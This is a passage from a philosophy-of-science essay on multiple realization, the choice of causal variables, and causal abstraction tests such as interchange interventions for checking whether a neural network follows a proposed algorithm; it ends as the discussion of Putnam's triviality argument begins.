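Shapiro proposed in 2000 that causal relevance should decide which differences make two things different realizations of the same kind. A red corkscrew and a blue one are not different realizations of a corkscrew, because colour does nothing to remove a cork. A steel one and an aluminium one are not different realizations either if both are stiff enough, because they are identical in the properties that make them good for removing corks.

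Shapiro then posed a dilemma about any two things that seem to do the same job differently. If they share the properties that matter for the job, they are not really different realizations. If they don't, hardly any interesting generalization is true of both, so there is little reason to class them together. He called the laws that remain, such as the law that all mousetraps can catch mice, "numbingly dull". In an example from materials science, Colin Klein (2008) noted that steel and glass can both be brittle, but few discoveries about brittle steel apply to brittle glass.

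This matters for transport because it suggests that sharing a function often gives researchers little to carry over. But the dilemma assumes that things with different relevant properties will behave differently in most ways that matter. Kenneth Aizawa pointed out in 2013 that differences can compensate for each other. A wire's resistance is R = ρL/A, where ρ depends on the metal, L is the length and A is the cross-sectional area. Ten metres of copper wire with a cross-section of 1 mm² has a resistance of about 0.17 ohms, and so does twenty metres with a cross-section of 2 mm². The wires have the same resistance even though they differ in length and thickness, which both affect it.

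Shapiro could answer that only the ratio L/A matters and that both wires have the same one, so they are no more different than the steel and aluminium corkscrews. Whether the wires differ in a relevant way then depends on whether the description has a variable for the ratio or separate variables for length and thickness. An electrician can predict the current from the ratio alone, but not how fast the wire heats up, because the longer wire contains four times as much copper and at the same current warms at first a quarter as fast.

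Carl Gillett (2003) replied differently. He argued that Shapiro assumes a *flat* view, on which a property and the properties that realize it belong to the same object. According to Gillett, scientists usually explain a property of a whole by properties of its parts, which he calls *dimensioned* realization. A diamond is hard because of how its carbon atoms bond and line up, but no carbon atom is hard. If realization relates parts to wholes, quite different parts could give two wholes the same property, and Shapiro can't rule this out by looking only at properties of the whole.

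In his reply, Gillett shows that the dilemma needs an extra premise, but doesn't say how alike two wholes must be to count as having the same property, or how different their parts must be. Miłkowski thinks the problem of choosing a grain is essentially the same on both views. Someone comparing two diamonds or two computers still has to decide which differences matter.

### Applying the conditions to eyes

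Octopus and primate eyes evolved separately, but both have a lens that projects an image onto a retina. Mark Couch (2004) denied that they are a case of multiple realization. He argued that a defender of multiple realization has to show both that the physical states are of different types and that the functions are of the same type. The eyes differ physically in their pigments, their retinas and how they focus. But they also respond to different light and have different reaction times, so Couch concluded that their functions are similar but not identical.

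Couch's standard is so strict that two people with slightly different eyesight would have eyes with different functions. Shapiro and Thomas Polger allow for some variation of this kind in *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016). In *The Autonomy of Psychology and Beyond*, they start from the "job description" of multiple realization, which is to be incompatible with brain-based theories of the mind. Mere variety is not enough for that. They require two things to be "differently the same", and spell this out in four conditions. Here are the conditions applied to the camera eye of a mammal, which has one lens, and the compound eye of a fly, which has many small facets pointing in different directions.

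1. *The science that studies the function classes the two together.* Students of animal behaviour class both as eyes, because both tell the animal which direction light is coming from.
2. *The science that studies the parts classes them separately.* Anatomists do, because one has a single lens and the other has facets.
3. *The features that separate them are among those that give them the shared function.* The lens sorts light by direction in one eye and the facets do so in the other, so this condition holds. It would fail if the eyes differed only in the colour of the iris.
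4. *The difference in the parts is more than a difference in how well or in what way each performs the function.* Flies see less sharply than most mammals. But a camera eye with vision as blurred as a fly's would still have one lens, so the difference in design is not just a difference in sharpness.

Camera and compound eyes therefore pass the test, as Polger and Shapiro say in the book. They had concluded the opposite in a 2012 article, but there they considered the eyes' light-sensitive chemicals. Both eyes catch light with such chemicals, so at a coarse grain they do the same thing in the same way. At a finer grain, the chemicals respond best to different wavelengths, so the eyes do different things in different ways. Eyes can pass the test for their optics and fail it for their chemistry, so asking whether "eyes" are multiply realized makes little sense unless we name a function and a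 feature.

The fourth condition also excludes a famous experiment in which researchers redirected nerve fibres from the eyes of developing ferrets, so that visual signals reached the part of the brain that normally handles sound. The ferrets could still see, but much worse than normal ferrets, which weakens the apparent evidence that two different brain areas can do the same job. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports a further objection from sceptics, that the rewired area had developed some of the anatomy typical of visual cortex. Polger and Shapiro conclude that the difference in the brains explains only a difference in sight.

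Mazviita Chirimuuta (2018) objected that the fourth condition would probably also exclude many cases that biologists find interesting, in which an organism maintains a function while its parts change. Polger and Shapiro designed their conditions to test an argument about minds and brains, and someone with a different purpose may not need all of them. A doctor who wants to know whether a rewired ferret can avoid obstacles might reasonably accept the animal's poor eyesight as good enough.

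### Does the material matter?

The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini separates three claims that people often confuse. A property is *variably realizable* if different things can have it, even if they work by the same mechanism. Two spring mousetraps, one with a wooden base and one with a plastic base, show only variable realizability. A property is *multiply realizable* if things can have it through different mechanisms, as when a spring trap and a glue trap both catch mice. It is *medium-independent* if, in addition, its inputs and outputs can be of different kinds. A mousetrap has to act on mice, but a till can represent a price by the position of a wheel or by a voltage, as long as it preserves the differences between prices.

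Piccinini defines computation as medium-independent, and many philosophers have inferred that minds are multiply realizable because they compute. In *The Puzzling Resilience of Multiple Realization*, Polger and Shapiro (2023) reply that this inference is circular, since the definition of medium independence already includes multiple realizability. They also argue that leaving a detail out of a description doesn't show that the detail is irrelevant. Physicists leave out many details when they describe a ball rolling down a slope, but nobody infers from this that rolling is multiply realized.

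A weaker property is often enough to carry a finding over from one system to another. Miłkowski recommends *substrate neutrality*, meaning that the organization relevant to a computation stays the same through certain physical changes. The two IBM computers have this property, so the same programs run on both, whether or not anyone counts the computers as different realizations.

Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, argues that what a brain does depends much more on its material than what a computer does. She accepts that function defines mental states, but holds that few materials could perform that function once it is described in enough detail. Philosophers have imagined replacing each brain cell with a chip that gives the same outputs for the same inputs, which sounds feasible if cells only exchange electrical pulses. But brain cells also respond to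 nitric oxide, a gas that diffuses through tissue, and to ATP, the molecule that cells use as fuel, and they alter their own future responses. Other cells, called astrocytes, help regulate the connections between them. A chip would have to reproduce all of this at the right speed, and perhaps only something very like a living cell could.

Cao also thinks people confuse an output with the process that produces it. A chess program may display its move on a screen or speak it aloud, and the players won't care which. That doesn't mean the process of choosing the move could run in any material.

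Her conclusion applies mainly to the full range of what a brain does. She is agnostic or even optimistic about other realizations of very specific abilities tested under restricted conditions, because fewer properties matter there. She mentions some successes of artificial neural networks. A researcher may therefore be able to carry over a finding about one narrow task from one system to the other, even if no chip could replace a brain cell.

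### Memory in flies, sea slugs and mice

John Bickle's favourite example, in his 2003 book, shows that systems do not always become more alike as descriptions become more abstract. Researchers therefore cannot assume that two systems will match if they are described coarsely enough.

Fruit flies, sea slugs and mice can all turn short-term memories, which are easily disrupted, into stable long-term ones, a process called *memory consolidation*. Their nervous systems are very different. Flies rely heavily on structures called mushroom bodies, while mice rely on the hippocampus. Sea slugs have neither, and researchers have mostly studied the connections between their sensory and motor cells. But a similar chain of events occurs inside the cells of all three. A signal raises the level of a small messenger molecule, cAMP, which activates an enzyme, PKA. PKA in turn activates a protein called CREB,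 which switches on genes whose products help changes in the cell's connections last.

| Description | Do the fly, sea slug and mouse match? |
|---|---|
| Short-term memories become long-term | Yes |
| Parts of the nervous system involved | No |
| cAMP activates PKA, which activates CREB | Yes |
| Exact make-up of these proteins | No |

Experimenters have altered a single protein in the pathway and produced animals that learn normally and remember for a short time but can't form long-term memories. A researcher who finds this in flies has good reason to look for it in mice, but she has no reason to expect a finding about the shape of the fly's mushroom bodies to apply to mice, even though brain anatomy is larger in scale than molecules and in some ways coarser.

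Two animals can have the same molecular pathway and still differ in anatomy, because the description of the pathway is not a more detailed version of the anatomy. It includes three kinds of molecule and omits which cells connect to which. A complete molecular description, with the place of every molecule, would include the anatomy, so the animals would differ under that description too. If two systems match under one description, they still match when a researcher merges states within it, but they may not match when she replaces its variables with a different set.

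The last row of the table comes from Aizawa's 2007 reply to Bickle. Because the proteins and the genes that code for them vary between species, Aizawa held that the pathway is itself multiply realized. Whether the variation matters depends again on the finding. For example, a drug that blocks PKA may work in both flies and mice if it attaches to a part of the enzyme that is the same in both, but may not if that part differs.

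Bickle expects many more cases like this, because evolution changes the important parts of widely used proteins very slowly. But shared molecules don't guarantee a shared function. Liver cells also use cAMP, PKA and CREB, but to help switch on genes for making glucose when an animal fasts.

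## Choosing the variables, and whether the choice can be principled

Whether flies, sea slugs and mice match depends on which variables a researcher chooses, and scientists have good reasons to study both molecules and brain anatomy. But the definition of a causal model also allows variables that no scientist would take seriously. If a researcher could use any variables, and let any physical state count as any value of them, she could make almost any two systems match. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several criteria for telling good variables from bad ones.

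### Grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave a famous example of a bad variable in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). An object is *grue* if it is green and examined before some chosen future date, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. The evidence fits "All emeralds are green" and "All emeralds are grue" equally well, but the first implies that emeralds dug up after that date will be green, and the second implies that they will be blue.

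Goodman argued that whether a definition has to mention a date depends on which words one starts with. The definition of grue mentions one and the definition of green doesn't, but let *bleen* be the reverse of grue, so that a bleen object is blue if someone examines it before the date and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with grue and bleen would have to mention the date to define green. One might still object that being grue depends on being examined, since an emerald would still have been green if nobody had examined it. Warren (2021) sets out the mirror-image claim a defender of grue could make, that the emerald would still have been grue, and therefore not green. Goodman's own solution was that people have successfully used "green" in predictions for a long time, which is a fact about their habits and doesn't show that green is the better variable in any other way.

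Causal variables raise the same problem. Suppose a lamp is on whenever its switch is up. Let Flip be 1 if the switch is up before noon or down after noon, and 0 otherwise. An experimenter who works only in the morning finds that setting Flip to 1 turns on the lamp, because that means putting the switch up. In the afternoon, setting Flip to 1 means putting the switch down, which turns the lamp off. Her experiments supported the rules Lamp = Switch and Lamp = Flip equally, but only the first still holds in the afternoon.

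Let Glow be 1 if the lamp is on before noon or off after noon. The rule Glow = Flip holds all day, so it carries over to the afternoon just as the ordinary rule does. Flip causes trouble only when combined with ordinary variables such as Lamp, so whether a variable is a good choice depends on the other variables in the model.

In 2007 Peter Spirtes showed that two different sets of variables can describe one causal system equally well, even when translating between them takes more than a trivial change like swapping up and down. Eberhardt (2016), in *Green and grue causal variables*, extended this result to linear models. In these models, each variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus an *error term* for everything the model leaves out. This suggests that no set of variables is the single correct one. For example, a plumber can describe the water running into a basin by the hot flow H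 and the cold flow C, or by the total T = H + C and the difference D = H − C. Either pair can be calculated from the other, since H = (T + D)/2 and C = (T − D)/2.

Eberhardt then asked whether the possibility of intervening, or a preference for simpler systems, could help choose between such sets. If the basin has two taps, turning the hot one changes H without changing C, but changing T without changing D requires turning both taps by the same amount. This seems to favor H and C, though someone who thinks in totals and differences could reply that the hot tap is the awkward control, because it changes both T and D.

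Simplicity sometimes helps more. Suppose the hot flow H fluctuates with a variance of 4 and the cold flow C, independently, with a variance of 1. The covariance of the total T and the difference D is then 4 − 1 = 3, so they tend to rise and fall together although neither causes the other. A model with T and D has to include this correlation, which a model with H and C doesn't need. Eberhardt (2019) similarly argues that arbitrary variables in general have correlated error terms, so that an intervention on a variable also acts on the error term. If the two flows had the same variance, however, the covariance would be zero and neither pair would be simpler.

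### Interventions with a definite effect

A natural minimum requirement for a variable is that setting it to a given value should have a definite effect. Total cholesterol fails this requirement for heart disease, and the epidemiologists Miguel Hernán and Sarah Taubman argued in 2008 that body weight fails it too. Whether obesity shortens life has no definite answer until someone specifies how people would lose the weight, because exercise, dieting and surgery affect health differently even if they remove the same number of kilos.

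Weight is a good variable for an engineer who wants to know whether a lift will carry its passengers, since the motor responds in the same way however they came to weigh what they do. *Well-defined interventions and causal variable choice* accordingly treats a variable's suitability as relative to the study.

The model alone does not show whether a variable meets the requirement. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) argues that modellers must state which real actions correspond to interventions on the model's variables, because otherwise it is unclear what the model predicts. If "reduce Weight by five kilos" includes amputation, a model based on dieters will give bad predictions. Data can sometimes reveal that a variable is ill-defined. Casini, Moneta and Capasso (2021), in *Variable Definition and Independent Components*, show that such variables can mislead the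 standard methods for inferring a causal diagram from data, and propose detecting them by separating the data into statistically independent sources.

This requirement excludes some bad variables but allows too many others. Flip passes, because at any moment setting it to 1 means putting the switch in one particular position. Extremely detailed variables also pass. A model that included the position and speed of every molecule in a person's body would leave hardly any room for ambiguity, but no doctor could use it. So we need some other reason to prefer a coarse variable when several variables have definite effects.

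### Yablo's pigeon

The philosopher Stephen Yablo offered such a reason in 1992. He imagined a pigeon called Sophie that pecks only at red things, and she pecks at a scarlet triangle. Yablo thought it was better to say that she pecked because the triangle was red than because it was scarlet, since a cause should be *proportional* to its effect. It should include enough to bring about the effect and no unnecessary detail. "Scarlet" is too specific, since Sophie would also have pecked at a crimson triangle, and "coloured" is too general, since she would not have pecked at a green one.

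James Woodward is the leading defender of *interventionism*, the view that causes are things we could in principle change to change their effects. In *Explanatory autonomy*, Woodward (2018) counts both answers about Sophie as true. On his minimal definition, X causes Y if at least one intervention on X would change Y. Repainting the scarlet triangle green would stop Sophie pecking, so its being scarlet is a cause. A stricter definition would require every change from scarlet to another colour to stop her. That would make the claim false, because she would still peck if the triangle were repainted crimson. Woodward prefers to treat proportionality as a further virtue that true causal claims have to different degrees. "Red" is a better answer than "scarlet" because it gives fuller information about when Sophie will peck.

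The proportional description of a cause depends on how finely we describe the effect. In Frederick Eberhardt and Lin Lin Lee's example of a penalty kick in football, a goalkeeper who wants to know only whether the ball will go left or right can use a coarse description of the kick, but predicting exactly where the ball will enter the goal takes a detailed one. If Sophie pecked harder at brighter reds, we would need to know the shade to predict the force of her pecks. Eberhardt, Fang and Zhang (2024), in *Proportionality and the Effect-of-Cause Question*, ask the reverse question of how finely to describe the effects of a given cause. Someone who starts with a drug and wants to know what it does faces that question first.

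### Stability and conditional irrelevance

Woodward also values *stability*. A causal relationship is stable if it still holds when background conditions change, which matters to anyone who wants to carry a finding from one system to another. The rule Lamp = Flip is unstable because it fails at noon. The rule for heart disease in terms of LDL and HDL was stable across the two populations on the new diet, but the rule in terms of total cholesterol wasn't.

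Stability tends to favour detail, however. The more of the relevant factors a researcher includes in her model, the fewer background factors can disrupt the relationships it describes. In the extreme, this might lead her to describe everything in terms of particles. Woodward's idea of *conditional irrelevance* explains when she can leave detail out. A detail is conditionally irrelevant to an effect if changing it while holding the coarse variables fixed does not change the effect.

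The pressure of the gas in a bottle rises if all its molecules speed up. But once we fix the temperature, volume and amount of gas, it makes practically no difference to the pressure which molecules are the fast ones. This conditional irrelevance requires every arrangement of molecules with the same temperature to produce the same pressure. It is a stronger condition than multiple realization, which requires only that some different arrangements produce the same temperature.

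Strictly, even a gas fails this test. If all the molecules happened to be in the left half of the bottle, they would exert no pressure on the right-hand end, whatever the temperature. This is so improbable that nobody will ever see it, and Woodward allows conditional irrelevance to be approximate. How much approximation to allow is a further choice, though it depends partly on how often exceptions occur in nature.

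Whether a detail is irrelevant also depends on the effect. The temperature of a gas fixes its pressure but not the path of a speck of dust floating in it, which depends on individual collisions. *Autonomy generalised* extends Woodward's idea to cases in which only some details remain relevant. For example, predicting what the electronic thermostat does in a power cut requires knowing about the mains supply but not the layout of the chip.

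Conditional irrelevance supports carrying coarse findings over from one system to another. If two bottles of gas have the same temperature, volume and amount of gas, and their remaining differences don't affect the pressure, then what we learn about the pressure in one will be true of the other.

### Franklin-Hall's objection

Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, argues that interventionism cannot justify the common feeling that abstract explanations, such as those of biology and economics, are sometimes best. In her view, it puts too few limits on the choice of variables, so it either gives no reason to prefer a more abstract explanation or favors one so abstract that it is almost empty.

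Both problems appear in the pigeon case. Suppose the variable for the triangle's colour has only two values, scarlet and green. Sophie pecks at the scarlet triangle and not the green one, so this variable fits her behaviour perfectly, and there seems to be no reason to replace "scarlet" with "red". We could avoid this by requiring a variable to cover all the possibilities. But suppose Sophie would also have pecked if someone had tickled her or offered her food. The variable that covers her pecking most fully then has the value "shown something red, or tickled, or offered food". Nobody thinks this is a better explanation than "The triangle was red".

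Woodward concedes that earlier formulations of proportionality, including his own, were inadequate. He replies to the second problem that Franklin-Hall's example confuses variables with values. The values of one variable exclude each other, as a triangle that is red all over can't be green all over. But someone can tickle Sophie the pigeon while showing her a red triangle, so redness and tickling are separate variables, and food is a third. Sophie pecks if Red = 1 or Tickled = 1 or Food = 1. If we merge the three variables into one, setting it to 1 could mean any of seven combinations. All seven make her peck, but only some include food.

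This works well against the tickling example, but it relies on knowing which things can vary independently, and the case of the total and the difference shows that people who use different variables may disagree about that. It also doesn't help with scarlet and green, where the best reply is to ask where we want to use the finding. If every triangle in a laboratory is either scarlet or green, "Sophie pecks at scarlet triangles" and "Sophie pecks at red triangles" make the same predictions. If the laboratory also has crimson triangles, only the finding about red predicts that she will peck at those.

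Franklin-Hall and Brad Weslake, another critic, also argue that fundamental physics would answer more questions about how things would have gone under different conditions than any higher-level science would. They conclude that an interventionist's only reason not to prefer physics is that the calculations are too hard. Woodward replies that an explanation answers such questions only if someone has shown what the answers are. In the mid-1950s Richard Feynman said he did not understand superconductivity, in which a material loses all electrical resistance, although he had helped create the theory that governs electrons. John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer won a Nobel Prize for showing what superconductivity depends on.

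Woodward's reply explains why scientists don't regard a derivation that exists only in principle as an explanation. But Franklin-Hall asks which explanation would be better if calculation were no obstacle, and Woodward mostly sets that question aside. For comparing two systems, conditional irrelevance offers a better answer, because it is a fact about the systems and doesn't depend on anyone's limitations. A being who could calculate everything would not need to ignore a gas's individual molecules, but she would still find that their details make practically no difference to the pressure once the temperature, volume and amount of gas are fixed.

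### Grouping states by what they cause

The criteria so far help to judge variables that someone has already thought of. Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2015), in *Visual Causal Feature Learning*, showed how to construct them from detailed measurements. Their method puts two detailed states in the same group if setting the system to either one has the same effect. If I is an image and T is what someone does on seeing it, images i₁ and i₂ belong together when

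P(T | do(I = i₁)) = P(T | do(I = i₂))

for every value of T. The groups are the values of the new variable. This deals with the grue switch. Suppose we take each combination of switch position and time of day as a detailed state and sort the states by their effect on the lamp. We get one group in which the switch is up and another in which it is down, whatever words we used to describe the states. We get Flip instead only if we sort them by their effect on Glow.

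Testing every possible image would take too many experiments, so the method first groups images by what people do when they happen to see them. These groups can differ from groups based on what the images cause people to do. Suppose a vertical bar in an image raises the chance that a person presses a button from 10 to 60 per cent. A hidden cause adds 30 percentage points and also makes a horizontal bar appear in the image. The table shows what an observer would see, and what an experimenter would find if she drew the bars herself and the hidden cause were present half the time.

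| Image | Chance of pressing, observed | Chance of pressing, bars drawn by experimenter |
|---|---|---|
| No bars | 10% | 25% |
| Horizontal bar only | 40% | 25% |
| Vertical bar only | 60% | 75% |
| Both bars | 90% | 75% |

Observation gives four groups and experiment gives two, because the horizontal bar predicts the button press without causing it. By the *causal coarsening theorem*, merging observed groups gives the causal groups, apart from exceptional cases, so the experimenter has to test only one image from each observed group. An exception would arise if the vertical bar and the hidden cause each added 40 points. Images with only a horizontal bar and images with only a vertical bar would then both show a rate of 50 per cent, so they would be in the same observed group despite having different effects. Such cases require an exact numerical coincidence. The theorem also assumes that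 there are no causal loops and makes a technical assumption about hidden causes.

In 2016 Chalupka and colleagues applied the method to winds and sea surface temperatures over the equatorial Pacific. Two of the groups it produced were El Niño and La Niña, the unusual warm and cold states that climate scientists already knew about. The researchers had not given it any information about when these had occurred. Simpler methods, which grouped temperature patterns alone or grouped wind and temperature patterns together, did not find El Niño. This is good evidence that the method can find variables scientists care about, but weaker evidence that the groups are causal, because nobody had intervened on the winds.

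Franklin-Hall's objection also applies to this method. If the detailed states include everything that might happen to Sophie, the method will group red triangles, tickling and food together, because they all have the same effect on pecking. A variable based on only one effect is little more than a forecast of that effect. If we also want to predict whether Sophie will be hungry afterwards, food gets a separate group. The method therefore gives useful variables only if someone first chooses a suitable range of effects. In practice, they also have to decide how similar two effects must be to count as the same.

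### Effective information

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel proposed a measure, *effective information*, that seems to require no such choices. It is higher when setting a system to different states leads more reliably to different results. In *When the map is better than the territory*, Hoel (2016) argues that some systems have a best level of description, which need not be the most detailed one.

One of his examples has four states. We can picture them as rooms in a house with a mouse in it. The doors between the first three rooms are open, and wherever the mouse is among them, a minute later it is equally likely to be in any of the three. The fourth room is shut, so a mouse in there stays there. To calculate effective information, we put the mouse in each room equally often and compare where it goes from that room with where it goes on average. Averaged over all four starting points, each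 room has a probability of 1/4. For each starting room, we add up p × log₂(p/q) over the rooms where the mouse might end up, where p is the probability of ending up there from this starting room and q is the average probability:

- From each of the first three rooms: 3 × 1/3 × log₂((1/3)/(1/4)) ≈ 0.415 bits
- From the fourth room: log₂(1/(1/4)) = 2 bits
- Average: (3 × 0.415 + 2)/4 ≈ 0.81 bits

We can merge the first three rooms into a single state, "open rooms", and keep the shut room as the other state. A mouse in either state stays there. We put it in each state equally often, so each outcome has an average probability of 1/2, and each state contributes log₂(1/(1/2)) = 1 bit. The coarse description therefore has 1 bit of effective information, compared with 0.81 for the detailed one. Hoel calls this *causal emergence*. He compares coarse descriptions to the codes that engineers use on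 noisy telephone lines, which send fewer different messages but send them more reliably.

The gain comes entirely from how often we put the mouse in each room. In the detailed calculation it starts in the shut room a quarter of the time, and in the coarse calculation half the time. If we keep the detailed description but start the mouse in the shut room half the time and in each open room a sixth of the time, we also get 1 bit. Merging the rooms therefore reveals no causal information that the detailed description lacks.

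Hoel accepts that the choice of model changes the pattern of interventions, and regards this as the source of the gain. Against the charge that experimenters impose the pattern, he suggests that nature may itself intervene on some systems in regular ways that favour a coarse description. That may be true of some systems, but we would have to study each one to find out, since the measure doesn't show it.

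Eberhardt and Lee raised a further objection in 2022: Hoel's measure can merge states that have quite different effects. Suppose a mouse lives in three rooms. From the first room, it is equally likely to be in the first or second room a minute later. From the second, it has an 80 per cent chance of being in the first and a 20 per cent chance of being in the second. A mouse in the third room stays there. The detailed description has about 0.97 bits of effective information, and merging the first two rooms raises this to 1 bit, so Hoel's measure favours merging them. But if there is a trap in the first room, it matters a great deal which of the two rooms we release the mouse in. "Put the mouse in the first or second room" is an ambiguous intervention, like "set total cholesterol to medium". Hoel avoids the ambiguity by defining the intervention as an even mixture, which gives a 65 per cent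 chance of reaching the trap, but any actual release puts the mouse in one room or the other, where the chance is 50 or 80 per cent.

They also found that the result depends on how often one observes the system. In one of their three-state systems, the measure merges two states if we observe every step but keeps all three separate if we observe every second step. A researcher comparing two systems by Hoel's method could therefore get a match or a mismatch depending on how often she measured them.

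### Variables that different observers share

John Wentworth and David Lorell took another approach in *Natural Latents* (2025). A *latent variable* is one that a model uses to explain observations but that nobody observes directly. Suppose two observers make all the same predictions about what they will observe, but explain their observations with different latent variables. Wentworth and Lorell asked when one observer can be sure that her latent variable is a function of the other's, so that knowing the value of the other's is enough to determine the value of hers.

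They found two conditions that guarantee this. For example, temperature can be the latent variable for two small samples of gas from distant parts of a bottle that has stood for a long time.

- *Mediation:* once we know the temperature, one sample tells us nothing more about the other.
- *Redundancy:* we can work out the temperature from either sample alone.

If another observer uses a different latent variable that also satisfies mediation, her variable must determine the temperature. Otherwise, the temperature could still vary after we had fixed her variable. We could then measure the temperature of one sample and learn the temperature of the other, which mediation rules out. If her variable also satisfies redundancy, the same argument in reverse shows that the temperature determines her variable, so the two variables differ only in their labels. Wentworth and Lorell show that the result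 still holds approximately when the conditions hold approximately.

This answers the worry that variables are merely conventional, because two observers with different interests can arrive at the same variable. But they have to agree on their predictions and on how to divide the observations into parts, and many systems have no latent variable that meets both conditions.

The shared variable can also contain far too much. Two blood samples from the same person share levels of LDL and HDL, but also a blood group and a complete set of genes. Total cholesterol satisfies redundancy, because either sample reveals it, but not mediation, because the samples have so much else in common. A variable that satisfies mediation has to include all of that as well, so a doctor who wants to predict heart disease still has to work out which part of it is relevant.

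### What interests decide

Craver argued that convention plays a part while criticizing a popular theory of natural kinds. The theory holds that a kind is a cluster of properties that some mechanism keeps together, so scientists can settle disputes about kinds by finding the mechanisms. Craver argued that human perspectives affect how we decide which mechanisms define a kind, when two mechanisms are of the same type, and where one mechanism ends and another begins. For example, we have to include the mains supply in a thermostat's mechanism to explain why it fails in a power cut, but not to explain how it responds to a cold room.

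Woodward agrees that interests determine what researchers try to explain, but denies that this makes causal claims subjective. He argues that once a researcher has chosen a specific goal, the nature of the system determines which variables serve it. The Brains Blog's *Going Against the Grain of Proportionality* similarly uses people's goals to judge how finely they should divide up causes. It notes that people usually say smoking causes lung cancer without specifying an exact number of cigarettes.

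This middle position is the most plausible if the question is specific enough. The researcher has to state the effect she wants to predict, the changes and systems she wants the prediction to cover, and how much error she can accept. Whether she can then treat several states as one doesn't depend on her tastes. Suppose she wants to predict whether the mouse in the four-room house will be in the shut room a minute from now. She can treat the other three rooms as one state without making her predictions worse. But if she wants to predict whether the mouse in the three-room house will reach the trap, treating the first two rooms as one state makes her predictions worse.

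Fixing the question in this way does move some of the convention into the question, but it does not settle which variables are good. Doctors who relied on total cholesterol had a clear and sensible question about heart disease but a bad variable, and they found this out by studying cholesterol rather than by reconsidering their interests. Fixing the question also adds little that is arbitrary, since anyone who wants to carry over a finding already has to state it precisely.

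Some choices remain open even then. The total and difference of the hot and cold flows may work as well as the two flows themselves. A stable rule may need more variables than a simple one, and there is no agreed way to weigh stability against simplicity. Researchers can use only variables they can measure. *A model-based approach to the problem of variable choice* calls this the "tyranny of availability" and accepts it as a legitimate reason for choosing variables. Woodward originally defined causes relative to a chosen set of variables but later gave this up. *Variable relativity of causation is good* (2022) defends his original practice.

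Two systems are harder to compare when the best variables for answering the same question differ between them, as they may. A repairer can use the carry from units to tens to predict what a mechanical register will show when a carry fails, but a computerized till adds in binary and has no such carry. She could merge the two kinds of carry into one variable, "some carry fails", but the two tills would still show different wrong totals. The only variables they share are too coarse to predict those totals.

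## Testing whether a system fits a high-level description

A researcher can't see what procedure a brain or neural network follows just by looking, as a repairer can with the wheels of a mechanical register, because thousands or billions of parts change together. The researcher has to propose a high-level description, such as "it adds the first two numbers and then the third", and test whether the parts behave as the description requires. The description must meet the standard of causal abstraction, which requires that matching interventions on the description and the system give matching results. Researchers check this in neural networks by swapping parts of the network's internal state, but a system can pass the check without following the procedure.

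### Causal abstraction and alignment maps

Paul Rubenstein and colleagues gave an exact form of the standard in 2017. Let L be the detailed model and H the high-level one. One rule, τ, translates states of L into values of H's variables, and another, ω, translates interventions on L into interventions on H. H is an *exact transformation* of L if, for every intervention i that ω translates,

τ(L after i) = H after ω(i)

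Intervening on the detailed system and then translating the result gives the same answer as translating the intervention and carrying it out on the high-level model.

Suppose an electronic machine adds three numbers, x, y and z. Its first circuit adds x and y and stores the sum as a voltage, at half a volt per unit. Its second circuit adds z. The high-level model has two rules, P = x + y and Total = P + z. If an engineer clamps the voltage at 3 volts while z is 1, the machine shows 7. The high-level model gives the same total, because 3 volts represents P = 6, and do(P = 6) makes the total 6 + 1.

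The rule that each volt counts as two units is an *alignment map*, which assigns detailed states to the values of a high-level variable. In 2019 Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern proposed a stricter relation, *constructive abstraction*, in which each high-level variable has its own group of detailed variables, with no overlap between groups. In *Causal Abstraction* (2023), Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues show that every such map amounts to three steps. The researcher drops some detailed variables, such as the temperature of the machine's casing, and merges others into one, such as the voltages on several wires. She then merges values, for example by counting 2.99 and 3.01 volts as the same.

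### The swap test

In a trained neural network, nobody knows beforehand which pattern of activity counts as P = 6. The swap test gets round this by letting the network produce the pattern itself. Geiger and colleagues call the operation an *interchange intervention*. It works like this:

1. Choose a high-level variable and the parts of the system that supposedly hold it.
2. Run the system on one input, the *source*, and record the state of those parts.
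3. Run the system on another input, the *base*, but replace the state of those parts with the recorded one. Let everything else run as usual.
4. Do the same in the high-level model, giving the variable the value it has for the source and taking everything else from the base.
5. Compare the two outputs, and repeat with many pairs of inputs.

The share of pairs on which the outputs agree is the *interchange intervention accuracy*.

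Suppose machine A adds x and y first, as above, and machine B adds y and z first. The table shows what happens when an engineer replaces the base's intermediate sum with the source's.

| | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|
| First step | P = x + y | Q = y + z |
| Second step | P + z | x + Q |
| Base (1, 1, 0) | P = 2, total 2 | Q = 1, total 2 |
| Source (0, 0, 1) | P = 0, total 1 | Q = 1, total 1 |
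| Base with the source's first sum | 0 + 0 = 0 | 1 + 1 = 2 |

The machines give the same total for every input, so they have the same function, but the swap shows that their algorithms differ. To detect the difference, the engineer has to choose a base and a source with different values of x − z. With the same base and the source (2, 5, 1), x − z is 1 in both, so A gives 7 + 0 and B gives 1 + 6, which are equal.

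The test can also reject a description that gives the right output for every input. Geiger and colleagues describe a small network that finds the larger of two positive numbers, a and b. Three units compute a − b, b − a and a + b, with 0 in place of any negative result, and the output is half the sum of the three. They present a higher-level description as an abstraction of this network, in which it checks whether a is at least as large as b and then copies the larger number. This description fails a swap. Suppose the base is (3, 5), the source is (7, 2), and the first two units are given their values from the source, 5 and 0. According to the description, the network should now copy the first number and output 3, but it outputs (5 + 0 + 8)/2 = 6.5. The network adds the gap between the two numbers to their sum and halves the result, so the rule Output = (a + b + Gap)/2, with the source's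 gap of 5, correctly predicts 6.5.

In these examples, each variable has its own parts, but networks often spread a variable over many units and use each unit for several variables. A version of machine A could do the same by storing 0.8P − 0.6z in one memory cell and 0.6P + 0.8z in the other. Its second step would recover the total as 0.2 times the first cell plus 1.4 times the second. With the base and source from the table, swapping only the first cell gives 1.56 and swapping only the second gives 1.44, although the machine does follow A's procedure, which predicts 0. To get 0, the engineer has to convert the cells back to P and z, swap P, and convert the result into cell values again. This conversion is a rotation of the axes. A method called *distributed alignment search* uses gradient descent to look for a rotation in a neural network that makes the swaps give the outputs the high-level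 model predicts.

### The triviality argument

Philosophers worried about overly permissive maps long before anyone ran swap tests. In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical object runs every program of a certain simple kind, an argument against the functionalism he had earlier defended. In 1992 John Searle claimed that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar.

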